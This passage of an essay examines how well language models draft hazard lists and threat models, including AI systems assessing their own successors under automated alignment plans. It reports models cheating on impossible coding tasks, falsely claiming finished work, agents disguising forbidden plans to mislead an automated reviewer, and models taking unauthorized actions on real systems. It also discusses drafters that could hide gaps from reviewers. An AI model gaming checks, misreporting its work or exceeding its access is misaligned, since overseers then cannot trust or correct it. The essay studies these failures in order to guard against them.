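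The models also had to rate each risk, and they wrongly dismissed 15 percent of the cases that engineers had rated as needing special safety measures. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41 percent. A hazard that an analyst lists and then wrongly dismisses is no more likely to get a safeguard than one that nobody listed.

Results look better when people judge only the entries a model produces. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the aircraft wheel brake example from the *STPA Handbook* and asked for 50 unsafe commands and 50 scenarios. Reviewers rated 39 of the commands and 49 of the scenarios as correct and useful. However, 22 of the scenarios involved hazards that the handbook had taken from other systems. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting data. They defend these entries by saying that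 STPA allows a scenario to be linked to a hazard without a specific unsafe command, but the entries don't help someone designing a brake. They also did not measure how many of the handbook's own unsafe commands the model recovered.

In a separate test, the model found a link that was missing from the handbook. The handbook listed unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation as a hazard, and physical injury to a patient or non-patient as a loss, but did not link the two. Adding the link improved an expert analysis, although both entries were already on the list.

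Models have done well when the answer was in a document they were given. *From Documents to Database* (2025) tested a small model on one part of an FMEA, listing where in a machine failures can occur. Given complete guide documents for 12 types of equipment, the model recovered 84 percent of the locations in experts' analyses, and 99 percent of its entries were correct. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, report accuracy of 70 to 90 percent for FMEAs drafted from diagrams, with much worse results when the diagrams were poor.

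AI systems have done less well on harder tasks. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA without human help. The models failed to consider the system as a whole or to follow up on their own earlier answers, which undermines the idea that a machine analyst is at least consistent. In a small manufacturing example, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS improved the hazards a model identified by leading it through a fixed series of steps. This took less expert time than a workshop, but the list was less complete than one produced by experts without AI.

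Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with published expert analyses of an emergency brake and an electricity-management system. They found that prompts written specifically for STPA made the answers more relevant but less comprehensive. ChatGPT was inadequate alone, but the researchers thought experts who worked closely with it might do better than experts without it.

### A slot for every unsafe command

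*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool that prevents one kind of omission. A language model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and way the command could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe command or explain why none applies. For each unsafe command, the software creates another slot for a rule to prevent it.

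The resulting table is complete relative to the control structure. But the model writes that structure freely, and if it omits a command, the software never creates the slots that would reveal the gap. Tetteh and colleagues had four models analyse the same system with the same instructions. Each command gets four slots, so the number of slots shows how many commands each model had included:

| Model | Slots | Commands in the model's structure |
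|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 62 |

All four tables fill every slot, although one is five times as long as another. The longest is not necessarily the best, since a model can split one command into several. But filling every slot doesn't show which model described the system properly either.

The tool would have the same difficulty with the stirred tank. It would create four slots each for "open the cooling valve" and "open the feed valve", and a model could fill all eight sensibly without mentioning that the solvent can react.

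### Recovering 29 known principles

The system analysed in that comparison was the safety-analysis tool itself. Tetteh and colleagues argue that such a tool has hazards of its own, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving no record of how it reached a conclusion. To prevent these faults, they wrote 29 principles, which they call the tool's constitution. Twenty-one concern how to write an analysis, and eight concern how to manage the tool, for example by logging every request to the model. They derived the eight management principles by applying STPA to tools of this kind, then tested whether models analysing the tool would recover the principles.

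| Pair of models | Principles for writing an analysis | Principles for managing the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor was the models' ability, not the wording of the principles. The stronger pair also recovered all eight management principles when it analysed a second tool, an assistant that reviews software, although the tool's description never mentioned logs or several of the other safeguards. The weaker pair produced none of the eight when it analysed a car brake, a medical pump and an aircraft landing system under the full instructions, so the models were not just repeating the same principles for every system.

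But the instructions in the main test already contained all 29 principles. Some even included specific unsafe commands to look for, such as a run that nobody can reproduce because the tool didn't record its settings. A high score therefore partly measures how well a model follows instructions. The weaker pair recovered six of the eight management principles without a constitution and only three with the full one. That suggests models can find many of these hazards without being told about them, but Tetteh and colleagues ran this comparison only with the weaker pair.

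The scoring was also crude, because a program searched each analysis for keywords and a longer analysis had more chances to match. When Tetteh and colleagues expanded the tool's description from 227 words to 490 without adding any components, the weaker pair's score on the management principles rose from three to eight. No safety engineers scored the analyses independently, and an AI judge's scores agreed only moderately with those from the keyword search.

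One earlier result did not hold up when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test with settings meant to remove randomness. In a preliminary run, the number of management principles recovered had risen as the constitution became stronger, reaching all eight only with the full version. In the repeat, the scores across five versions, from no constitution to the full one, were 6, 2, 3, 2 and 3. Further repeats suggested that much of this variation was noise. This is a good reason to distrust any claim about a model's thoroughness that comes from a single run.

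The constitution did help with known mistakes. Giving the model the 21 writing principles raised the share of answers rated fully safe from 10 percent to 80 percent on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis. The tool also checks for overconfidence and flags any analysis described as "complete".

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) evaluates eight models on sorting security threats into standard categories. The larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent and too small for reliable threat modelling.

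### What a test of finding the unknown would need

Most of these studies measure recall, the share of an existing list that a model reproduces. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) is unusually clear about the assumption this involves. The researchers scored a program for diagnosing breakdowns against causes named by two experts, 35 for one breakdown and eight for another, and assumed that the experts' list included the true cause. If it doesn't, a program can match the experts perfectly and still miss the true cause.

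Scoring against an expert list can penalize a model for finding a hazard the experts missed. Suppose a model had analysed T2's reactor in 2007 and written that sodium might react with the solvent above 390°F. If the expert list lacked that reaction, an examiner would have marked the model's most important entry as false. T2's reactor is no longer a good test, because any recent model may have learned about the reaction from the Chemical Safety Board's report.

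A proper test needs real hazards that appear in neither the model's training data nor its instructions. One option is to plant them. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) applies this idea to software, using programs with deliberate security flaws. If the programs are public, however, their flaws may be described in the model's training data. The person who plants a hazard must also have thought of it, so the test cannot show whether a model would find hazards that no one has thought of.

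Examiners could also test a model on accidents that happened after its training ended. For example, they could give a model trained before November 2024 the documents that existed before the accident at the caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, and see whether it identified the runaway decomposition. They would have to choose the documents without letting their knowledge of the accident guide them.

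Examiners would also have to investigate any hazards the model lists that nobody else has, with laboratory tests if necessary, and count the false ones. A plant with 50 chemicals has 1,225 possible pairs. A model that listed every pair would include any dangerous one, but the list would be little use to an engineer who could run only ten tests. A human team with the same documents and a similar budget would provide a fair comparison.

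The test would also need many hazards. A model that found all 20 hazards in a test could still miss up to about 14 percent of similar hazards, at 95 percent confidence. The result would be much weaker evidence about hazards unlike those in the test.

### Counting several models as several analysts

A second model might find a hazard that the first one misses, as happens with human teams. This helps more when the models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested whether models make different mistakes mostly by using questions with known answers, so the evidence for hazard lists is indirect.

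*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore each miss fewer hazards but be more likely to miss the same ones.

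In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how many independent analysts a group of models is worth. A group of k models whose errors have an average correlation of r is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

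All nine models were wrong, meaning they disagreed with the majority of 100 people, on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would have been expected. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Still, a manager would be unwise to treat nine AI-drafted hazard lists as nine independent analyses.

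Choosing models from different companies reduces the number of hazards they both miss by less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. Their formula also applies to missed hazards. If two models each miss a share p of the hazards, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is p² + r × p(1 − p).

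| Share each model misses | Correlation | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0 | 9 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.36 | 17 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.26 | 14 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.36 | 10 percent |

In this example, using more accurate models helps more than using more varied ones. The example's correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who used one method of reading the models' internal activity and found 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With that method, mixing families reduced shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, mixing families increased them from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

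A hazard team can keep any valid entry that even one model finds, rather than taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much the two methods can differ on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent correctly, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

That last figure is probably too optimistic for hazard lists, because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares multiple-choice and written answers to the same set of difficult science questions. With multiple choice, at least one model answered almost every question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, there were some questions that none of them got right. Listing hazards is much closer to writing an answer than to choosing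 one. Pooling the lists also pools their false entries, which someone then has to check. In the test by Tetteh and colleagues, four models together recovered no more principles than Claude Sonnet 4 did alone.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models often gave very similar answers to prompts with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the evidence weaker than it looked, because the original study had no human answers for comparison and its measure often rated different ideas as similar. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this.

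When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river, while 23 other comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven answers. If hazard lists follow the same pattern, asking again will mostly produce the familiar hazards and only occasionally a rare one. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so an analyst could ask one model to start from the chemicals, another from maintenance and a third from sabotage. This may bring out hazards that the models can identify but seldom list. It can't supply a fact that is missing from all the models, and an overlap estimate based on their lists would not reveal that the fact was missing.

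## What can be checked when an AI drafts the threat model for its successor

Some researchers want AI systems to take over most AI safety research, with each generation studying and assessing the next. That work includes identifying what could go wrong, so an AI would draft the threat model for its successor. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of this plan and then criticizes it.

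Developers first satisfy themselves that an AI called Agent 0 isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Many copies of Agent 0 then work alongside people to make Agent 1 safe and to estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developers put Agent 1 to work, and its copies help assess Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the research at each step. The hope is that each agent will be able to assess the next if the next is only a little more capable.

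### The case for handing over the work

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues that people need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and that they can trust to do it. They would not have to work out for themselves how to make a superhuman AI safe. Leike argues that people could check the AI's work because it is in their own field, and that the AI could solve the problem if people could eventually have done so. AI has already taken over some of this research at Anthropic, where Leike works on alignment. By January 2026, its model Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts.

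If AI makes AI development much faster while safety research still depends on a small number of people, those people may run out of time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) proposes first automating the research that experiments or proofs can check, then using it to find better ways to judge the rest.

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) compares the AI with the people it would replace. If the AI is more capable and more trustworthy than they are, handing over the work improves safety, even if some danger remains.

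That comparison matters because people's hazard lists also have gaps, as the two hospital teams' lists did. An AI's threat model could omit a good deal and still be better than the one people would have written. But as with Kaplan and Garrick's defence of nuclear power, this argument helps only if somebody can estimate which list has the larger gaps.

Threat modelling may also be one of the hardest parts of the research to hand over to AI. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some work just by checking whether a number went up, and ordinary science and mathematics by experiments and proofs. For what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and thinking about the future, people can do little except think, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Experiments can test some entries in a threat model, but working out what an AI that nobody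 has built might do is largely conceptual.

Leike acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, despite considerable effort. He suggests that models could make up for poor judgement about what is worth studying by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting results. Repetition can show that a result is real, but it gives no information about ideas that no model tried.

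### How an honest assessment could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail catastrophically even if no agent is scheming. Researchers can't test a powerful AI by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful AI. Nobody has clear criteria for that judgement, and people tend to make systematic errors in it. An AI that learns from people's ratings will pick up the same errors, so its reviewers are unlikely to notice them.

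Someone then has to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest the next agent is safe but may all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If they do, extra papers add less evidence than they seem to, as with barriers that share a common cause of failure. If every paper depends on the theory and it has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the probability that all ten are misleading is at least 5 percent.

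In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Hazard lists improve in a similar way. The Chemical Safety Board's report on T2, for example, recorded the reaction between sodium and diglyme for later teams. But if an assessment wrongly clears a dangerous AI, its developers may deploy it before anyone finds the error, and the harm could be too great for anyone to benefit from the lesson.

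This reasoning is mostly about future systems, but current models provide some evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29 percent of samples. A model that falsely reports finishing tasks might also report a thorough search for hazards that it never carried out.

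Bowkis and colleagues address completeness in a footnote, where they count steering the whole body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, among the important tasks that people supervise badly. In the early stages of the plan, people would still judge how well the experiments covered the possibilities. Later, agents would propose the research directions and write more of the assessments, and people would look over the results much as a funding body does. There would also be more to cover, because a more capable AI has more ways to misbehave and researchers have to test for them. A good threat model for Agent 1 could therefore be a poor one for Agent 2.

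### From mistakes to omissions

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to spot than errors in human research. They mainly discuss mistakes in what AI agents write. Most of their reasons also seem to apply to what an agent leaves out, though that goes beyond the paper.

They expect that pressure to win approval will concentrate an AI's errors among those that reviewers don't catch. Reviewers can mark down a wrong entry after reading it, but can mark down an omission only if they already know of the hazard. Suppose an AI has 100 serious hazards and its reviewers know of 60. Training can teach the drafter to list those 60, and the reviewers will then find nothing missing even though the list omits the other 40. Training might even widen the gap if reviewers dislike entries that seem far-fetched and the drafter learns to leave them out.

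Leike argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 proposal for a version of the plan, that judging an idea is often easier than producing one. A reader raised a related objection in the discussion, that rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. With omissions, Leike's claim is doubtful even if nobody is being fooled, because a reviewer has to think of a hazard to notice that it is missing.

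AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't. In an example from the paper, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. An AI drafting a threat model might likewise omit a hazard so basic that no reviewer would think to look for it. Engineers know a good deal about the mistakes tired human teams make but have much less experience with the mistakes in AI-drafted lists.

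If one copy of an agent misses a hazard, the other copies probably will too, since they share their training. The paper comes close to discussing such omissions when it describes a group of studies that all treat gradient hacking, in which an AI deliberately influences its own training, as outside their scope. If the next agent learns to do it, all of their conclusions fail together. An agent and its successor may also have learned from much the same data, so the drafter could overlook a fault in its successor because it has the same fault.

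Agents can also produce more research than people can read carefully, and a missing entry is probably harder to notice in a list of 5,000 than in a list of 50. Developers could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developers would then be trusting the agent's judgement of what matters. An agent making that selection for a threat model could leave out something more.

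The last reason is that people may be unable to follow the agents' arguments. In a threat model, this would matter most for exclusions, where the drafter has to explain why some danger can't arise. Reviewers who don't understand the explanation can't tell whether the danger was rightly excluded or should have been on the list.

This does not show that an AI's list would be worse than a person's. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure any of the five effects, and an AI that has read every published incident report might omit far less than a human team. But their argument is a good reason to put little weight on a review in which people read the finished list and find nothing wrong. Such a review would be even weaker evidence if the drafter had an interest in leaving something out, because it could choose the gaps its reviewers were least likely to find.

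### Automated researchers and known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of the plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults of language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five standard tests.

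The leading method for each fault also improved the model's score on a test that the agents never saw. Experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

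One experiment came closer to the plan because it used a weaker AI to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting version scored 65 percent on simulated audits covering the ten faults. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

In all these experiments, people had already named the fault and found a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures as a gap in the approach, because the agents have nothing to improve against without a test. Even a named fault may need several tests, since when agents worked to improve on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others.

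The agents also tended to settle on whatever method dominated the published research. When the problem was agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique, and when it was power seeking, 95 percent did. Agents that explored more widely didn't get better scores. Narrow exploration does little harm when the aim is to raise a score, because one good method is enough. It could do much more harm in a search for hazards, since an agent that keeps returning to the best-known research will mostly find hazards that are already well known.

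### Checking the checker

A developer checking the drafter will ask how it might leave something out, such as by relying too much on published cases, defining the system too narrowly, stopping the search too early, or avoiding entries that reviewers tend to reject. These possible failures form another hazard list, with the drafter as the system, so Ladkin's question "how do you know?" applies to that list too. If a second AI writes it, someone has to ask what that AI might miss.

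Tetteh and colleagues ran into this regress when they analysed safety-analysis tools like their own. They linked each resulting rule to the code that enforces it, so anyone can check, for example, that the software logs every request. The code can't show that the rules cover every way the tool might go wrong, because that depends on what the analysis included.

Checking can still help despite the regress. Ladkin's method is open to a similar chain of doubts, which is meant to end in a description short enough for people to judge by reading it. A list of one drafter's weaknesses might be shorter than a list of its successor's hazards, and experiments can test some of the entries. At some point, though, people have to judge for themselves whether the remaining list is good enough, and they may be wrong.

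Under the plan, the problem also recurs with every generation. Suppose each agent has a 95 percent chance of catching every critical hazard in its successor. The chance that ten generations pass without a critical omission is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Clymer accepted that errors could compound if nobody was watching for them, but argued that agents could keep correcting small faults as they arose, especially if the agents varied enough to fail in different ways. This might work well for faults that affect how an agent behaves in tests. An omission leaves much less to notice, so a later agent may have to think of the hazard independently.

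### A human list written first

People can check the AI's list by writing their own before they read it, since the AI's entries would influence what they think of. Any valid hazard that appears only on the human list proves that the AI's list is incomplete and may suggest where to look for other gaps. The comparison can't reveal a hazard missing from both lists, and an estimate based on their overlap would not count it either.

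Chen and colleagues did something similar with research ideas. Their human researchers could use AI to search for papers and write up a proposal, but had to come up with the idea themselves. The same rule would suit hazard lists. It would get harder to follow as agents took over the research, because fewer people would know enough about the latest systems to write a useful list.

Comparing the lists also takes care, since two entries can describe one hazard in different words. Tetteh and colleagues first used a program that compared entries by their labels, and it reported complete disagreement when models used different names for the same thing. They replaced it with a program that counted shared words, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a program that compared meanings. A developer who used either of the first two methods would conclude that many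 hazards were missing from a list that in fact included them.

### Hazards hidden from the drafter

Developers can also test the drafter on hazards they already know. They might remove every mention of 20 known hazards from the documents they provide, or plant 20 in a test system, and count how many the drafter lists. Either way, they can compare its list with a complete one, which they can never have for the real system.

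Suppose the drafter finds all 20. If it misses a share q of such hazards, and finds or misses each one independently, the probability of a perfect score is (1 − q)²⁰. When q is 14 percent, this is about 5 percent. A drafter that misses more than about 14 percent of such hazards would therefore get a perfect score less than one time in 20, which makes 14 percent the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. Longer tests give tighter bounds:

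| Planted hazards, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate (95 percent) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

A single miss among the 20 raises the bound from 14 to about 22 percent. The bound is too low if many of the hazards share a mechanism. If the 20 consist of four mechanisms with five variants each, and the drafter always finds or misses a mechanism as a whole, the test has only four independent results. With no misses, the bound is then 53 percent.

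These figures apply only to hazards like those in the test. Suppose 70 percent of the successor's real hazards resemble the planted ones, and the drafter misses all of the others. It could find all 20 planted hazards and still miss 30 to 40 percent of the real ones.

Removing a hazard from the documents may also achieve little if the drafter read about it during training. Clymer suggests removing a whole year of AI safety research from an AI's training data and seeing whether it rediscovers the results. This would be a much better test, but it would be so expensive that developers could probably run only a few. Tetteh and colleagues ran a cheaper test with 29 known principles, but the instructions in its main version contained the answers.

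The reviewers could be tested in a similar way. Bowkis and colleagues propose, as future research, that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from AI, tries to catch them. To test for omissions, the first team could instead delete entries from a good threat model, along with anything else in the document that points to them. If the reviewers notice only three of 20 deletions, their approval of a real threat model is weak evidence that it is complete.

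### Accidents the drafter has not read about

An accident more recent than a drafter's training data can sometimes show whether the drafter would foresee something that surprises the experts, which planted hazards can't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test with research problems that people have since solved. To use the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer could give a model trained before July 2026 the plans for OpenAI's tests and ask what might go wrong. An entry about agents with separate tasks joining forces to attack another company should count as a prediction, while "unauthorized network activity" would be too broad.

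Chen and colleagues propose training a model specifically to forecast new failures. Given one generation's abilities, training and known faults, it would predict the faults of the next. The known faults of past generations would serve as the correct answers in training. They have not built this forecaster, though it would address the gap they name more directly than any of their experiments.

The main difficulty is the small number of suitable accidents. A drafter that foresaw three out of three could still miss up to 63 percent of similar ones, at 95 percent confidence. Developers could use an older model, for which more accidents would be new, but that would test the older model and not the drafter. With either model, the test would cover only hazards that had caused an accident and that someone had recognized afterwards.

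### Other drafters and outside standards

A second drafter from a different company can reveal gaps that come from the first company's data or training. Matching lists are much weaker evidence of completeness than differing lists are of a gap, because models from different companies share many errors. One reader of *Alignment is not solved* argued that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other's work, and that this protection disappears if one family of models does all the research. The reader added that researchers make too many small judgements during a project, even about what to plot, for anyone to double-check them all.

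Barrett and colleagues use language models as a panel of experts to estimate probabilities for a safety case, including the probabilities of doubts about it. They think this could be more reproducible and transparent than asking people. But a panel can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, and it can't estimate the probability of a doubt that nobody has raised.

With a published standard, critics can check whether a threat model covers each required category and gives reasons for each exclusion. Stelling and colleagues have tried this on companies' published frameworks. One framework excluded misalignment from its usual risk analysis "because of its exploratory nature". They scored its justifications for exclusions at 10 percent, partly because it gave no reason for leaving out other risks, such as AI systems that copy themselves. They also wanted companies to look for new AI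 abilities that change a familiar risk, such as taking in much longer texts.

A standard can't be used to show that its categories are broad enough. An AI might also learn to meet its wording without serving its purpose. In the study by Chen and colleagues, eight of the 1,601 methods involved an attempt to mislead the automated reviewer that approved proposals, for example by disguising a forbidden plan.

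Human authors can also meet a standard only on paper. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists eight numbered pathways to catastrophe, then adds a section called "Other pathways". A catch-all category like this makes the list formally complete without identifying another pathway.

Outside experts can at least judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed a different section of the same report, on the risk that Anthropic's models could automate research and development. Anthropic had called the risk of catastrophe very low, but METR did not think the section adequately supported that conclusion.

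### Rewards for finding what is missing

Developers could also pay people, or train AI systems, to find omissions. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that rewarding originality changes what agents produce. When they accepted only methods that an AI judge rated new enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for one fault and from 42 to 66 for another. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In simulated audits, the more original method did much better on one fault and worse on the other. Rewarding originality in a hazard list would probably produce both useful and fanciful entries, which somebody would have to tell apart.

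That decision is the weak point. In the discussion of Clymer's proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to have AI solve alignment, imagined a foundation that holds an essay contest about its own mistakes. If the judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay, an AI trained on their decisions will learn to be reassuring. Clymer agreed that training an AI to tell people what they want to hear would not work, and proposed training it to improve its views over time as reasonable people do. The people training it would still have to recognize good reasoning, even when they disliked the conclusion.

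A reward is more reliable when an experiment decides who gets it. At T2, anyone who suspected that the solvent could react with the sodium could have proved it in a sealed test cell. The equivalent for an AI would be to produce the harmful behaviour under controlled conditions. This is practical for some hazards, but for others the experiment would be too dangerous or would need a more capable AI than anyone has built.

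### Learning from incidents

Developers already revise their threat models after incidents. When Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, it had not considered the platforms on which outside contractors rate and test its models. Its filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on those platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access in that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic included the problem in its August report and raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

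The company found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This was a sensible use of an incident report, because it added a specific entry to the list and lowered the company's confidence in the rest. However, an incident can improve a threat model only if it leaves a record and someone examines it. Here, the setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging, so nobody could find the problem later without going back to the raw transcripts.

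Anthropic also had Claude check a draft of the August report for omissions. Claude had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that Claude called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the company had withheld an informative incident. So an AI reviewer can find things a company knows but has left out of its report, which is a different task from finding a hazard that doesn't appear in the company's records.

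Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes several incidents from tests in which the company's models had no cyber safeguards. In three of them, the models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment connected the models to the internet. In another, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. The next drafter can learn from these incidents, but they involved models that newer ones will replace. Developers also cannot wait for an incident report on hazards that could cause a catastrophe the first time they occur.
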